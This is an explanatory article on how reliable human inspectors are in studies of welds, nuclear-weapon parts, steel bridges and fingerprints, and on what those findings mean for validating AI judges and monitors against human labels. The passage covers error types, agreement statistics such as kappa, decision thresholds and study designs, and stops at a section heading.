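# How reliable human inspectors are, and what that means for validating AI evaluators

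## What it means to measure an inspector

Inspection means examining items or cases one at a time and deciding whether each meets a standard. Bridge inspectors, fingerprint examiners, pathologists, auditors and airport baggage screeners all do this for a living. Researchers have studied inspectors since the early twentieth century. According to See, Drury and colleagues in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (2017), the most consistent finding is that human inspectors are imperfect.

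AI evaluators now do a version of the same job, assessing the output or behaviour of other systems. A judge or grader scores quality or correctness, and a safety monitor flags harmful content or misconduct. To validate an evaluator, developers usually have it label some cases that people have also labelled, and count how often the verdicts match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models to grade medical AI. Thirteen of these gave plain rates of agreement with experts, which ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

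In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, an AI judge and six people labelled model responses for violations of a rubric. The judge matched the people in 86.7% of 180 comparisons. Where two people had labelled the same responses, they matched each other 88.9% of the time. The paper reasonably concludes that the judge was about as consistent with people as people were with one another. But the comparison had no verified correct labels, so the figures don't show how often the judge was correct, whether it more often missed violations or flagged false ones, or how much of the agreement would be expected by chance.

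### Two ways to be wrong

Take 1,000 welds, of which 50 have cracks. An inspector flags some and passes the rest, and afterwards a laboratory cuts every weld open to find out the truth. The result might look like this:

| | Cracked (50) | Sound (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector flags | 38 detections | 95 false alarms |
| Inspector passes | 12 misses | 855 correct passes |

The detection rate is the share of defective items that the inspector flags, here 38 of 50, or 76%. Medical researchers call it sensitivity and computer scientists call it recall. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the inspector flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. Prevalence is the share of all items that are defective, here 5%.

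The share of correct verdicts is a poor summary of the table because sound welds outnumber cracked ones nineteen to one. This inspector gets 893 of 1,000 right, or 89%, but a colleague who passed every weld without looking would get 95%. The low prevalence of cracks also means that most flags are false alarms. Only 38 of the 133 flagged welds have cracks.

The two errors also have different consequences. A miss lets a faulty part out of the factory, while a false alarm adds waste and expense. An error rate is therefore hard to use without knowing which error is more common. See and colleagues put the typical rate in complex inspection tasks at 20% to 30% and add that in manufacturing misses are much more common than false alarms.

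An AI judge can behave like the colleague who passes everything. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), a judge decided whether explanations written by AI models accurately described the accompanying code. It agreed with an author's own labels on 102 of 105 responses, but it had called all 105 accurate and so missed all three inaccuracies the author had found. Three cases are too few to establish the judge's detection rate, since a judge that catches half of such faults would miss three in a row one time in eight. However, the 97% agreement is no evidence that the judge can catch any.

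### Accuracy, repeatability and reproducibility

Accuracy is how often an inspector's verdict is correct. Repeatability is how often one inspector gives the same verdict on the same item twice, and reproducibility is how often different inspectors give the same verdict on it. PCAST, the council that advised President Obama on science and technology, called for measuring all three in its 2016 report on forensic science, and used "reliability" to mean all of them together. Statisticians often use the word for consistency alone. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014) follows the common convention of calling agreement with a gold standard "validity" and agreement with another rater "reliability". A judge described as "reliable" may therefore be accurate or only consistent, depending on the writer's definition.

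Inspectors can be perfectly consistent and still miss many defects. Suppose two weld inspectors learned from the same manual that faint lines near the edge of a weld are scratches in the paint. In 12 of the 50 cracked welds, the crack looks like one of these lines. Both inspectors pass those 12, flag the other 38 and pass every sound weld. They agree on all 1,000 welds, and they repeat every verdict a month later. Each inspector's detection rate is 76%, and comparing their records would not reveal the 12 cracks they missed.

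*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments in which the researchers knew which pairs of prints came from the same finger. No two examiners wrongly declared a match on the same pair, but they often made wrong exclusions on the same pairs, ruling out a finger that had left the print. When examiners were retested some months later on pairs they had got wrong, they repeated none of the four false matches included in the retest but 30% of the wrong exclusions. A second examiner would therefore have had a good chance of catching a false match but a worse chance of catching a wrong exclusion.

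Two raters have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same items more often than expected by chance. This matters for AI evaluators because an evaluator that shares a person's blind spots can agree with that person's mistakes, so errors in the human reference may raise the evaluator's score as well as lower it.

### Agreement beyond chance

Some agreement comes free. Two inspectors who each pass nearly everything will match on most items even if they flag at random. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts that part:

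κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and Pₑ is the share expected to match if each inspector kept their own overall flagging rate but chose which items to flag at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

Say that inspectors A and B each flag 10 of 100 items, and 5 of those are the same items.

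| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 |
| A passes | 5 | 85 |

The two inspectors agree on 90 of the 100 items, 5 that both flagged and 85 that both passed, so Pₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would flag an item with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so Pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Although the inspectors agree on 90% of the items, mostly ones they both passed, their agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect.

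The formula gives zero for the judge that called everything accurate, as Zhang and Coston report, because an evaluator that never flags anything agrees with the reference exactly as often as chance predicts.

Kappa varies with prevalence, so kappas from samples with different mixes of cases are hard to compare. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, used data from two veterinary eye specialists who judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding. On left eyes, the specialists agreed in 53 cases (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of the shared verdicts were "yes" and one was "no". When the researchers altered the data so that the shared verdicts split 27 to 26, leaving the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77.

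Reporting agreement separately for each verdict is more informative. Agreement on a verdict is twice the number of items on which both inspectors gave it, divided by the total number of times the two inspectors gave it. For the real left eyes, this is 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no", so the problem was with the "no" verdicts. For inspectors A and B, it is 94% for passes and 50% for flags.

There is also a case for not correcting agreement for chance, since inspectors do not normally decide at random. Ulery and colleagues made raw percentage agreement their main measure, arguing that a realistic correction needs some model of how randomness enters the decision. Still, anyone who reports only the raw percentage should say how often each verdict occurred.

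The verbal labels that authors attach to kappa deserve little weight. *EUDAIMONIA* calls its judge's kappa of 0.71 "substantial", following a scale by Landis and Koch. According to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* (2023), Landis and Koch themselves described their cut-offs as arbitrary. The choice of statistic can matter more than the label. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) used AI judges to assess humanitarian situation reports. Its plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't specify a statistic. All four judges passed on raw agreement, but only one passed on kappa.

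### Where the inspector draws the line

Evidence of a defect usually comes in degrees. *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (Swets, 1992) describes how a threshold, or cut-off, converts such evidence into a positive or negative decision. Moving an inspector's threshold trades missed defects for false alarms, or the reverse.

Signal detection theory, one of the two theories that inspection researchers use most, makes the trade exact. Imagine that each weld arouses some degree of suspicion in the inspector, that suspicion follows a bell curve among sound welds and another among cracked ones, and that the cracked welds average two standard deviations higher. The inspector flags whatever exceeds the threshold. Here is the same inspector with the same eyesight at three settings, on the same 1,000 welds:

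| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Cracks caught (of 50) | Sound welds flagged (of 950) | Correct verdicts (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 2% | 25 | 22 | 953 |
| Middle | 76% | 10% | 38 | 95 | 893 |
| Low | 93% | 31% | 47 | 293 | 704 |

An inspector can thus reach almost any detection rate by flagging more items, so a rate of 93% means little without the false alarm rate. The share of correct verdicts is not a good measure either, since it is highest at the setting that misses half the cracks. The distance between the two bell curves stays fixed. Psychologists call this distance d′ and estimate it by converting both rates into standard deviations and subtracting: d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate). It is about 2 in every row.

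A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. Metz recommended it for medical imaging in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (1979). A better inspector has a higher curve, while one who is only more suspicious operates further along the same curve. This difference is easy to overlook when an AI monitor catches more than a human reviewer did. The monitor may only be flagging more readily, and checking this requires comparing false alarms too.

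Equally good inspectors can also disagree because they use different thresholds. If one used the high threshold and another the low one, they would differ on nearly 300 of the 1,000 welds even if both perceived every weld identically. Inspectors don't always choose their threshold deliberately. According to See and colleagues, too little time for inspection leads to missed defects and too much leads to false alarms.

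### Questions of fact and questions of judgment

All of this assumes that a right answer exists. A weld either has a crack or doesn't, even if finding out means destroying it. But there may be no right answer about whether a summary is good, since competent readers may want different things from it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates several reasons why human ratings vary. Raters may interpret the task differently, for instance over whether a long answer is a helpful one. They may lose concentration. Or they may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable and pick one because the form allows only one answer. Only the lapse of concentration is clearly a mistake, but a table of agreement rates doesn't distinguish it from the other causes.

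Many inspection jobs mix fact and judgment. Two fingerprints either came from the same finger or did not, but there is no absolute criterion for whether a smudged print holds enough information for an examiner to decide. Ulery and colleagues therefore used the word "error" only for conclusions that contradicted the known source. To assess decisions about whether a print held enough information, they treated other examiners' verdicts as the best available substitute for truth.

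The same mixture appears in AI evaluation. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared a panel of AI judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.97 for the criterion "No Referral" and 0.34 for "Embellishes". Much of the gap is probably because a reader can look for a referral in the text but has to interpret the reply to judge embellishment. A rare category could also have lowered the kappa for "Embellishes".

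On contestable questions, the score depends heavily on whose opinion serves as the reference standard, the answer researchers treat as correct. In one study reviewed by Li and colleagues, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the majority of experts in 51%, but neither figure is its accuracy. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), pooling several people's ratings into one label does not remove this problem and can make AI judges appear to match or surpass people.

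### What each kind of study can show

Only a study with known answers can fill in the whole two-by-two table. The investigators plant defects, or confirm them independently, and count misses and false alarms. PCAST considered such tests the only way to establish the validity of methods that depend on an examiner's judgment. Their weakness is that they differ from ordinary work. The investigators choose the mix of cases, the inspectors usually know they are being tested, and the colleagues who would normally check their verdicts are absent.

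Repeated ratings need no answer key, so researchers can collect them on real cases and on contestable questions. They measure repeatability and reproducibility. On a yes-or-no question of fact, they also give a lower bound on the error rate, because two inspectors who disagree cannot both be right. If a pair disagrees on 12% of items, their error rates must add up to at least 12%. They don't give an upper bound, because when both inspectors make the same error, their ratings agree.

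Observing inspectors at work shows how they perform under real conditions, with time pressure, noise and few defects. It seldom shows whether the items they passed had defects, because hardly anyone re-examines those items. False alarms come to light when someone follows up a flag, so they are easier to count than misses, which may surface years later or never.

Experiments can show what causes errors by changing one condition, such as the defect rate, the time allowed or the lighting, and holding the rest steady. The results may depend on how closely the set-up resembles the job. For studies of airport screening, Ann Speed's team at Sandia National Laboratories wrote software that imitates the X-ray console and ran it on computers at live checkpoints, so that the officers worked amid the usual noise while the researchers knew what was in every bag.

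## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers have run tests like Speed's, with the answers known in advance, on people who inspect weapon parts, steel bridges, aircraft and fingerprints for a living.

### Parts for nuclear weapons

Judi See (2015), in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, tested 82 inspectors from the laboratories and plants that maintain US nuclear weapons. They examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect and rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the acceptable ones.

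The slides *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) describe a test using small foil tabs from components critical to both detonation and safety. Defects included tears, creases and misplaced stake marks. Some were matters of degree. For example, whether a fold in the foil counted as a defect depended on its size. Participants needed at least a year of routine experience inspecting parts, and they trained until they reached 90% accuracy before the test began. They spent about a minute on each tab.

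They performed below the training standard in the test. A group that correctly judges 85% of defective parts and 65% of acceptable ones must have an overall accuracy between 65% and 85%, whatever the mix of parts. Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of defect, ranging in See's preliminary data from about 10% for some types to about 90% for others, so a good average may hide a defect that inspectors nearly always miss.

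See compares the 85% detection rate with an industry average of 80% and concludes that these inspectors were not vastly better, and that their detection rate depended on an unusually high scrap rate. In signal detection theory, catching 85% of bad parts while rejecting 35% of good ones corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4, compared with 2 for the weld inspector in the earlier example. With the same d′, an inspector who rejected only 10% of good parts would catch about 56% of bad ones. This calculation is rough because it treats the averages of 82 people as the rates of one. Scrapping many good parts may also be a sensible policy for nuclear weapons.

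The study also tested a remedy in which inspectors rated their confidence in each verdict, and a second inspector re-examined only the parts that an earlier one had judged with low or medium confidence. The plan was for each participant to inspect 100 tabs and then 40 of these doubtful ones, which would account for the total of 140. Early data suggested that the second inspection might help, but in the final analysis it was neither effective nor efficient. The scheme also cannot catch a defective part that an inspector confidently passes, because nobody looks at it again.

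### Cracks in a steel bridge

See planned to report results only for the whole group, so her averages don't show how much individual inspectors differed. *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) reports those differences for a test at Purdue University. The researchers hung steel specimens from a frame 25 feet above the ground, laid out like a two-span highway bridge. Thirty bridge inspectors examined 147 painted specimens from a man-lift, in the same order and with the same instructions. A wooden deck shaded the steel as a concrete one would, and cross-braces got in the inspectors' way.

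The painted specimens contained 70 cracks, from half an inch to 5⅜ inches long. The researchers had grown most of them in a laboratory by loading the steel repeatedly, which is how fatigue cracks form under traffic. They had cut the rest at rivet holes with a machine.

On average, inspectors took just over four hours and found 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65%. The best found 60 (86%) and the worst found 22 (31%). Inspectors also made an average of 90 false calls, which are reports of cracks in places with no known defect, so about two in three reports were wrong. The number of false calls ranged from 14 to 268. This count is harsh because it includes "possible" cracks that inspectors had only marked for follow-up. It also can't be turned into a false alarm rate, since a piece of steel has no fixed number of places where someone might report a crack.

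Campbell and colleagues saw no tendency for inspectors with more false calls to find more cracks. There would have been one if the inspectors had differed only in how suspicious they were, so some were better than others at finding cracks or at recognising them.

All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks. The longest measured 3¼ inches and lay at the edge of a weld. Yet 23 inspectors found the shortest crack in the test, a half-inch one at a rivet hole. Chance cannot explain the three unanimous misses. If each inspector had a 50% chance of finding a given crack, independently of the others, all 30 would miss it about once in a billion tries. Their errors were correlated because some cracks were hard for everyone to find. If the researchers had used the inspectors' consensus as the reference standard, they would have recorded those three places as sound, with unanimous agreement.

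#### Probability-of-detection curves

Engineers summarise this kind of test with a probability-of-detection (POD) curve, which relates the chance of finding a crack to its length. The Purdue data consisted of 2,100 results, one for each inspector and crack, and each was either a hit or a miss. A statistical model fits a smooth curve to such results. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of detection rises in a straight line with crack length *a*:

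ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = b₀ + b₁*a*

Engineers usually quote two points on the curve. The 50% point is the crack length that inspectors find half the time, and the 90% point is the length they find nine times in ten. At Purdue these were 1 inch and 5½ inches. The odds of detection at those lengths are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, so under the simple formula inspectors would find a 3-inch crack about 73% of the time.

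The 90% point is uncertain because it lies just beyond the longest crack in the test and the results were too scattered to put a 95% confidence limit on it. Three inspectors were no more likely to find long cracks than short ones. Without those three, the 90% point falls to 4½ inches, while the 50% point stays at 1 inch.

The curve probably overstates how often inspectors would find short fatigue cracks away from rivet holes. Of the 24 cracks in the shortest size range, up to 1½ inches, 17 were the machine-cut ones at rivet holes. At a given length, inspectors were about 16 percentage points more likely to find a crack at a rivet hole than one of the other two types.

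The width of a crack's opening may be a better guide to how visible the crack is than its length. For the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Assessment of Remote Visual Examination* (2018), teams of commercial inspectors looked for cracks in test specimens using remote visual methods, as they do inside reactors. The width of the opening largely determined whether they detected a crack, and length mattered much less.

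#### Experience and skill

Experience hardly predicted performance at Purdue. With other factors held constant, an inspector's chance of detecting a crack was 0.2 percentage points lower for each additional year on the job, or 4 points lower over twenty years. Inspectors who took longer or had attended more training courses did slightly better. All 30 could read the smallest print on the eye chart, so eyesight does not explain the differences between them either.

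A plausible reason is that the inspectors had little practice with fatigue cracks. The researchers learned from talking to the participants that most had seen very few real ones in their careers. An inspector can spend years examining bridges without learning what such a crack looks like or finding out that they missed one. Campbell and colleagues recommended that inspectors pass a practical test after completing their courses.

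Experience seemed to help more in an earlier test on aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes how twelve inspectors from four airlines each spent two days on ten tasks at a hangar run by Sandia National Laboratories, inspecting a Boeing 737 and sample panels with well-documented flaws. Inspectors with more aviation experience did better, as did those who worked more slowly. But in a group of twelve, one or two people can produce such a pattern.

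The differences between inspectors were again large. In a search for cracks emerging from under rivet heads, the 90% point was between 0.16 and 0.36 inch for eleven of the inspectors and 0.91 inch for the twelfth. Inspectors who did well on one task did not necessarily do well on the others, so a good score on rivets is weak evidence that someone can find other flaws. Most inspectors missed flaws more often because they didn't notice them than because they noticed and misjudged them.

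### Fingerprints and inconclusive verdicts

Fingerprint examiners have more options than See's inspectors, who had to accept or reject every part. They compare a latent print, which is a mark left on a surface, with a print taken deliberately from a known person. If the latent print is too poor to use, they call it "no value". Otherwise they can declare an identification (the prints came from the same finger), an exclusion (they did not) or an inconclusive result.

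In 2011 the FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, published the first large test of fingerprint examiners' decisions. It was a "black box" study, which looks only at what examiners decide and not at how they decide it. Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. The false positive rate (wrong identifications) was 0.1%, and the false negative rate (wrong exclusions) was 7.5%. Five examiners made a false identification, while 85% of all examiners wrongly excluded at least one matching pair.

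According to the National Institute of Justice's *History and legacy latent fingerprint black box study*, lawyers introduced the results in court almost immediately. The 0.1% is the error rate among different-finger pairs, but the same history wrongly describes it as one error in every 1,000 identifications.

#### The 2025 study

The FBI has since moved to a larger fingerprint database. Searching it is more likely to turn up a stranger's print that closely resembles the latent one, which could lead to more false identifications. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports a new test using prints from searches of this database. Each of 156 practising examiners was assigned 100 pairs of prints. Both prints came from the same finger in 20 pairs and from different fingers in the other 80.

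To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, add some details. The examiners did not know the ratio of matching to non-matching pairs, and they could not skip or reorder pairs, so nobody could put off the hard ones. The latent prints came from only 23 people, which limits the variety of fingers. Some examiners did not finish, leaving 14,224 responses:

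| Response | Same finger (2,830 responses) | Different fingers (11,394 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

A false positive rate can be far from the share of identifications that are wrong. The study's 0.2% rate amounts to about 23 false identifications, against roughly 1,770 correct ones, so about 1.3% of all its identifications were wrong. If the two kinds of pair had been equally common, about 0.3% would have been wrong.

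#### What to do with "inconclusive"

Almost a third of the responses were "inconclusive" or "no value", and the error rate depends on how one counts them:

| Method of counting | Error rate, same finger | Error rate, different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions as a share of all responses | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Wrong conclusions as a share of identifications and exclusions | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| All responses except the correct conclusion | 37% | 30% |

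Each row measures something different. The first two give nearly the same rate for how often examiners identify the wrong person, which is the error that matters to someone worried about false accusations. A detective who wants to know how often examiners recognise matching prints needs the last row, which shows that they miss more than a third.

Whether an inconclusive verdict is a mistake depends on the pair of prints. Suppose ten examiners compare the same five pairs, and a fifth of their answers are inconclusive. If all ten examiners gave this answer for the same pair, that pair probably contained too little information. If instead two examiners called every pair inconclusive while the other eight always reached a conclusion, those two were probably too cautious. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires looking at how the inconclusive answers are distributed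 across examiners and pairs.

Examiners contribute to the variation. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute differences between examiners to implicit personal thresholds, and argue that a scale with three conclusions is too coarse to represent what examiners think. Retests support this. When Ulery and colleagues gave 72 examiners some of the same pairs about seven months later, the examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed verdicts became inconclusive, and few examiners reversed themselves completely.

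The same issue arises when people labeling AI outputs can answer "unsure". If developers drop those items before scoring an AI judge, they remove many of the hardest cases, and the judge's measured accuracy will probably rise.

#### Who made the errors, and who repeated them

One of the 156 examiners made most of the false identifications in the 2025 study. Without this person, the false identification rate would have been about 0.1% or less. The researchers point out that when errors are this rare, the measured rate depends heavily on who takes part. The rate is also a poor predictor of any one examiner's accuracy, which may be much better or worse than the average.

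No examiner repeated another's false identification, even though an average of about 75 examiners judged each different-finger pair, but other examiners did repeat 15% of the wrong exclusions. If this means that another examiner who saw the same pair had a 15% chance of making the same mistake, that is more than three times the overall rate of 4.2%. Wrong exclusions were therefore correlated, as in the earlier FBI-Noblis data.

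Different examiners can also make the same false identification if the prints are similar enough. In a 2013 study funded by the National Institute of Justice, Neumann and colleagues counted 11 false identifications among 124 examiners who compared one pair of very similar prints. A test with few such pairs could miss the problem. Hicklin and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that the larger database had increased false identifications, and suggested that precautions at some agencies may be working.

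Palm print examiners also make one kind of error much more often than the other. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a test in which 226 examiners made 12,279 decisions, with a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. The review concludes that examiners set their thresholds to avoid false identifications, which leads to more wrong exclusions. The weapons inspectors erred in the other direction, rejecting many good parts but catching most of the bad ones. Both policies make sense given the consequences of each kind of error.

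### The "20% to 30%" figure

See and colleagues cite Drury and Fox (1975), who edited a book on human reliability in quality control, as the source of their 20% to 30% error rate for complex tasks. See's 2014 slides give the same range as a finding of her 2012 literature review for Sandia National Laboratories, *Visual inspection*. The "industry average of 80%" in her 2015 paper looks like the same estimate expressed as a success rate. The number is still used, for example in an R&D World article about a new AI tool for inspecting ceramic parts, where Sandia engineer Jesse Adamczyk said manual inspection in industry is around 80% effective.

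Several of these statements may go back to the same 1975 source, so they may not confirm each other independently. Also, not every published error rate is a measurement. Michelle Stallard's error probabilities of 35% and 40% for the inspection of metal castings come from a model that combines earlier experiments with expert judgment.

The 20% to 30% range also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms, and results vary widely among tests that report them separately. *Studies of Visual Inspection* (Schoonard, Gould and Miller, 1973), one of the older studies, tested trained inspectors of small computer chips. They missed 23% of defects, which is within the range, but their false alarm rate was only 2%.

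| Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (Schoonard and colleagues) | 23% | 2% |
| Weapon parts (See) | 15% | 35% |
| Bridge cracks (Campbell and colleagues) | 35% | 90 per inspector |
| Palm prints (*Interpol review*) | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| Fingerprints (Hicklin and colleagues, 2025) | 4.2% | 0.2% |

The rates in the fingerprint row are wrong conclusions as a share of all responses, so inconclusive verdicts lower both. Other tasks fall well outside the range. See and colleagues give a minimum of about one error in 1,000 for very simple accept-or-reject tasks, and they cite detection rates of around 50% for penetrant testing, in which inspectors look for surface flaws that a liquid has made visible.

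The figure does support the modest claim that skilled people often make mistakes on complex inspection tasks, so nobody should assume that their verdicts are correct. But it is not a usable estimate of the error rate for a particular group doing a particular job. Developers who want to know how often their human labellers are wrong will have to test them on the kind of material they label.

### Do the results apply to real work?

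The main objection to these tests is that they differ from ordinary work in ways that could change the error rates. Examiners who answered the call for volunteers, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), knew that the study would measure their accuracy. The researchers thought that being observed might have affected how the Purdue inspectors recorded their findings. People may concentrate harder in a test than on the job, so their usual performance could be worse.

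Defects are also much more common in tests. The Purdue frame had 70 cracks in 147 painted specimens, and inspectors were told that any specimen could have several. On a real bridge, an inspector may not expect to find any cracks, and people tend to miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare.

When defects are rarer, a larger share of flags are also false alarms, as with the welds. At See's rates, inspectors reject 85% of defective parts and 35% of good ones. If half of all parts were defective, 29% of the rejected parts would be good. If only 5% were defective, 89% of the rejected parts would be good.

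Other differences make tests harder than the job. At Purdue, eleven inspectors found just 11% of the cracks in weathered, unpainted steel. Rust had gradually covered these cracks, which would not happen on a real bridge because traffic keeps opening and closing them. The same inspectors found 4% of cracks from the ground, partly because the steel hid some from view. The researchers dropped both parts of the test. Fingerprint studies leave out the additional safeguards that laboratories use to catch errors, so their rates apply to individual examiners and not to the laboratory's final reports.

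Since some of these differences raise test results and others lower them, nobody can correct a result by adding or subtracting a standard amount. The absolute rates are therefore the least reliable findings. Comparisons within a test are more reliable because every participant faced the same artificial conditions. An unusual setting might lower everyone's detection rate, but it is a weaker explanation for why one inspector found 60 cracks and another found 22.

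Researchers have responded to the objection by making tests more realistic. The Federal Aviation Administration described its aircraft test as a link between the laboratory and the field. Speed put her software at live airport checkpoints to find out whether conditions such as noise mattered, and so that officials would take the results seriously, since many of them had once been screeners and had their own ideas about the job.

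Her team collected data from more than 1,000 officers at ten airports. Differences between individuals were often far larger than the effects of the conditions the team varied. No tests of eyesight, reasoning or visual search, alone or in combination, explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy. These results make it less likely that the artificial bridge caused the large, unexplained differences at Purdue.

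Blind testing solves the problem of test awareness. A manager slips cases with known answers into the ordinary workload, and the inspector handles them as real ones. Realistic surroundings alone are not enough, because officers at a research computer still know they are in a study. Blind testing can also keep the defect rate close to normal. According to *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, a survey of 338 examiners, forensic laboratories have been slow to adopt the practice, although examiners whose laboratories use it view it more favourably than other examiners do.

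Blind testing is also a slow way to measure rare errors. Hicklin and colleagues (2025) needed more than 11,000 comparisons of prints from different fingers to record about 23 false identifications. A laboratory that blind-tested one such pair a week would take more than 200 years to make that many comparisons.

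## Studies in which several inspectors rate the same thing

When researchers have no answer key, they can give the same items to several inspectors, or to one inspector twice, and compare the verdicts. The inspectors have to work independently, since someone who has seen a colleague's verdict may copy it. An inspector who rates an item twice needs enough time between ratings to forget the first.

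### Condition ratings for bridges

State inspectors in the US rate three parts of each highway bridge from 0 to 9: the deck that carries the traffic, the superstructure that holds up the deck, and the substructure underneath. The federal government uses these ratings to divide money among states and to decide whether a renovation qualifies for aid. National inspection standards date from 1971, but the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) was the first comprehensive study of how reliable the inspections were.

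Forty-nine inspectors from 25 state agencies did ten tasks on seven bridges, with the same information, instructions and tools. Six tasks were routine inspections, which produce condition ratings. Two were in-depth inspections, in which the inspector looks for specific defects at close range. Inspectors did the last two in teams, following their own state's procedures.

On average, the inspectors gave each part of a bridge between four and five different ratings. From this spread, the Federal Highway Administration predicted that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. These percentages fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If ratings follow that curve, two inspectors chosen at random will differ by two points or more over a quarter of the time.

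A spread of two points on a ten-point scale is larger than it sounds, because the inspectors used only part of the scale. Compared with the researchers' reference ratings, they tended to rate good parts too low and poor parts too high. Many of their ratings were therefore between 5 and 7, and an inspector who gave every part a 6 without looking at it would have been within a point of those ratings.

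The disagreements also set a minimum error rate, because even if the most common rating for each part was always right, every other rating was wrong. According to *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges*, at least 48% of the ratings must have been wrong, and 58% were wrong if the researchers' reference ratings were correct.

Some of these differences may not be errors, since an inspector who is one point off the reference may only have read the definitions differently. The researchers suspected that the definitions were not precise enough for reliable ratings and recommended revising the system. Some inspectors were also more lenient than others. Those who rated one type of part above the reference tended to do the same for the other types, much as fingerprint examiners have personal thresholds. Experience, general education and an engineering licence had little relation to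 the ratings. Glenn Washer, a co-author, told Claims Journal in 2007 that he worried less about the quality of the inspectors than about how well their methods worked.

Inspectors' notes and photographs also varied, according to *Routine Highway Bridge Inspection Condition Documentation Accuracy and Reliability* (2004), so a reviewer would have had trouble using them to settle these differences. On one bridge, inspectors took an average of about seven photographs each, but only four subjects were photographed by more than half of them.

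### Cracks that nearly everyone missed

The researchers knew about particular defects on the two bridges used for in-depth inspections, and had planted some of them. They could therefore count the defects inspectors missed as well as their disagreements.

| Defect | Bridge | Inspectors who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing paint | First | 100% |
| General corrosion | First | 98% |
| Planted crack in a small weld | First | 7% |
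| Planted missing rivet head | First | 5% |
| Failing paint | Second | 66% |
| Three bolt defects | Second | 19% to 32% |
| Seven small weld cracks | Second | 2% to 7% |

Graybeal, Phares and Rolander (2002) concluded in *Visual Inspection of Highway Bridges* that inspectors were likely to notice widespread defects but unlikely to detect local ones such as cracks. On the second bridge, the 44 inspectors had more than 300 chances in total to report a weld crack and did so 12 times, a detection rate of 3.9%. Of the 44, 37 found none of the seven cracks.

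These inspectors would still have scored well on reproducibility. At a detection rate of 3.9%, two randomly chosen inspectors would agree about a given crack more than 90% of the time, nearly always because both missed it.

Many inspectors seem not to have been looking for cracks. About 40% gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look. Those who found cracks tended to get closer to the welds, view them from more angles and use a flashlight. The lack of searching may partly explain why the detection rate was so far below the 65% at Purdue, where inspectors knew the specimens could contain cracks.

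In another task, 22 teams mapped the areas of a concrete deck that had delaminated, or split into layers below the surface. Most dragged a chain across the deck and listened for changes in the sound. The researchers found in their own survey that about 19% of the deck had delaminated, and only five teams came within five percentage points of that. Some of the differences may be drawing errors, since the teams could not mark the deck and had to record their findings on unlined paper.

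Combining the teams' maps gave very different answers depending on the rule:

| Area counted as delaminated if marked by | Share of deck |
|---|---|
| At least one team | 69% |
| At least three teams | 40% |
| At least five teams | 21% |

The areas marked by at least five teams matched the researchers' map fairly well. But only 0.4 square metres had marks from 15 or more teams, so under a rule requiring two-thirds of the teams to agree, nearly the whole deck would have counted as sound. Without a reference map, it would be hard to know that five was a good cut-off.

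### Breast biopsies and the middle of the scale

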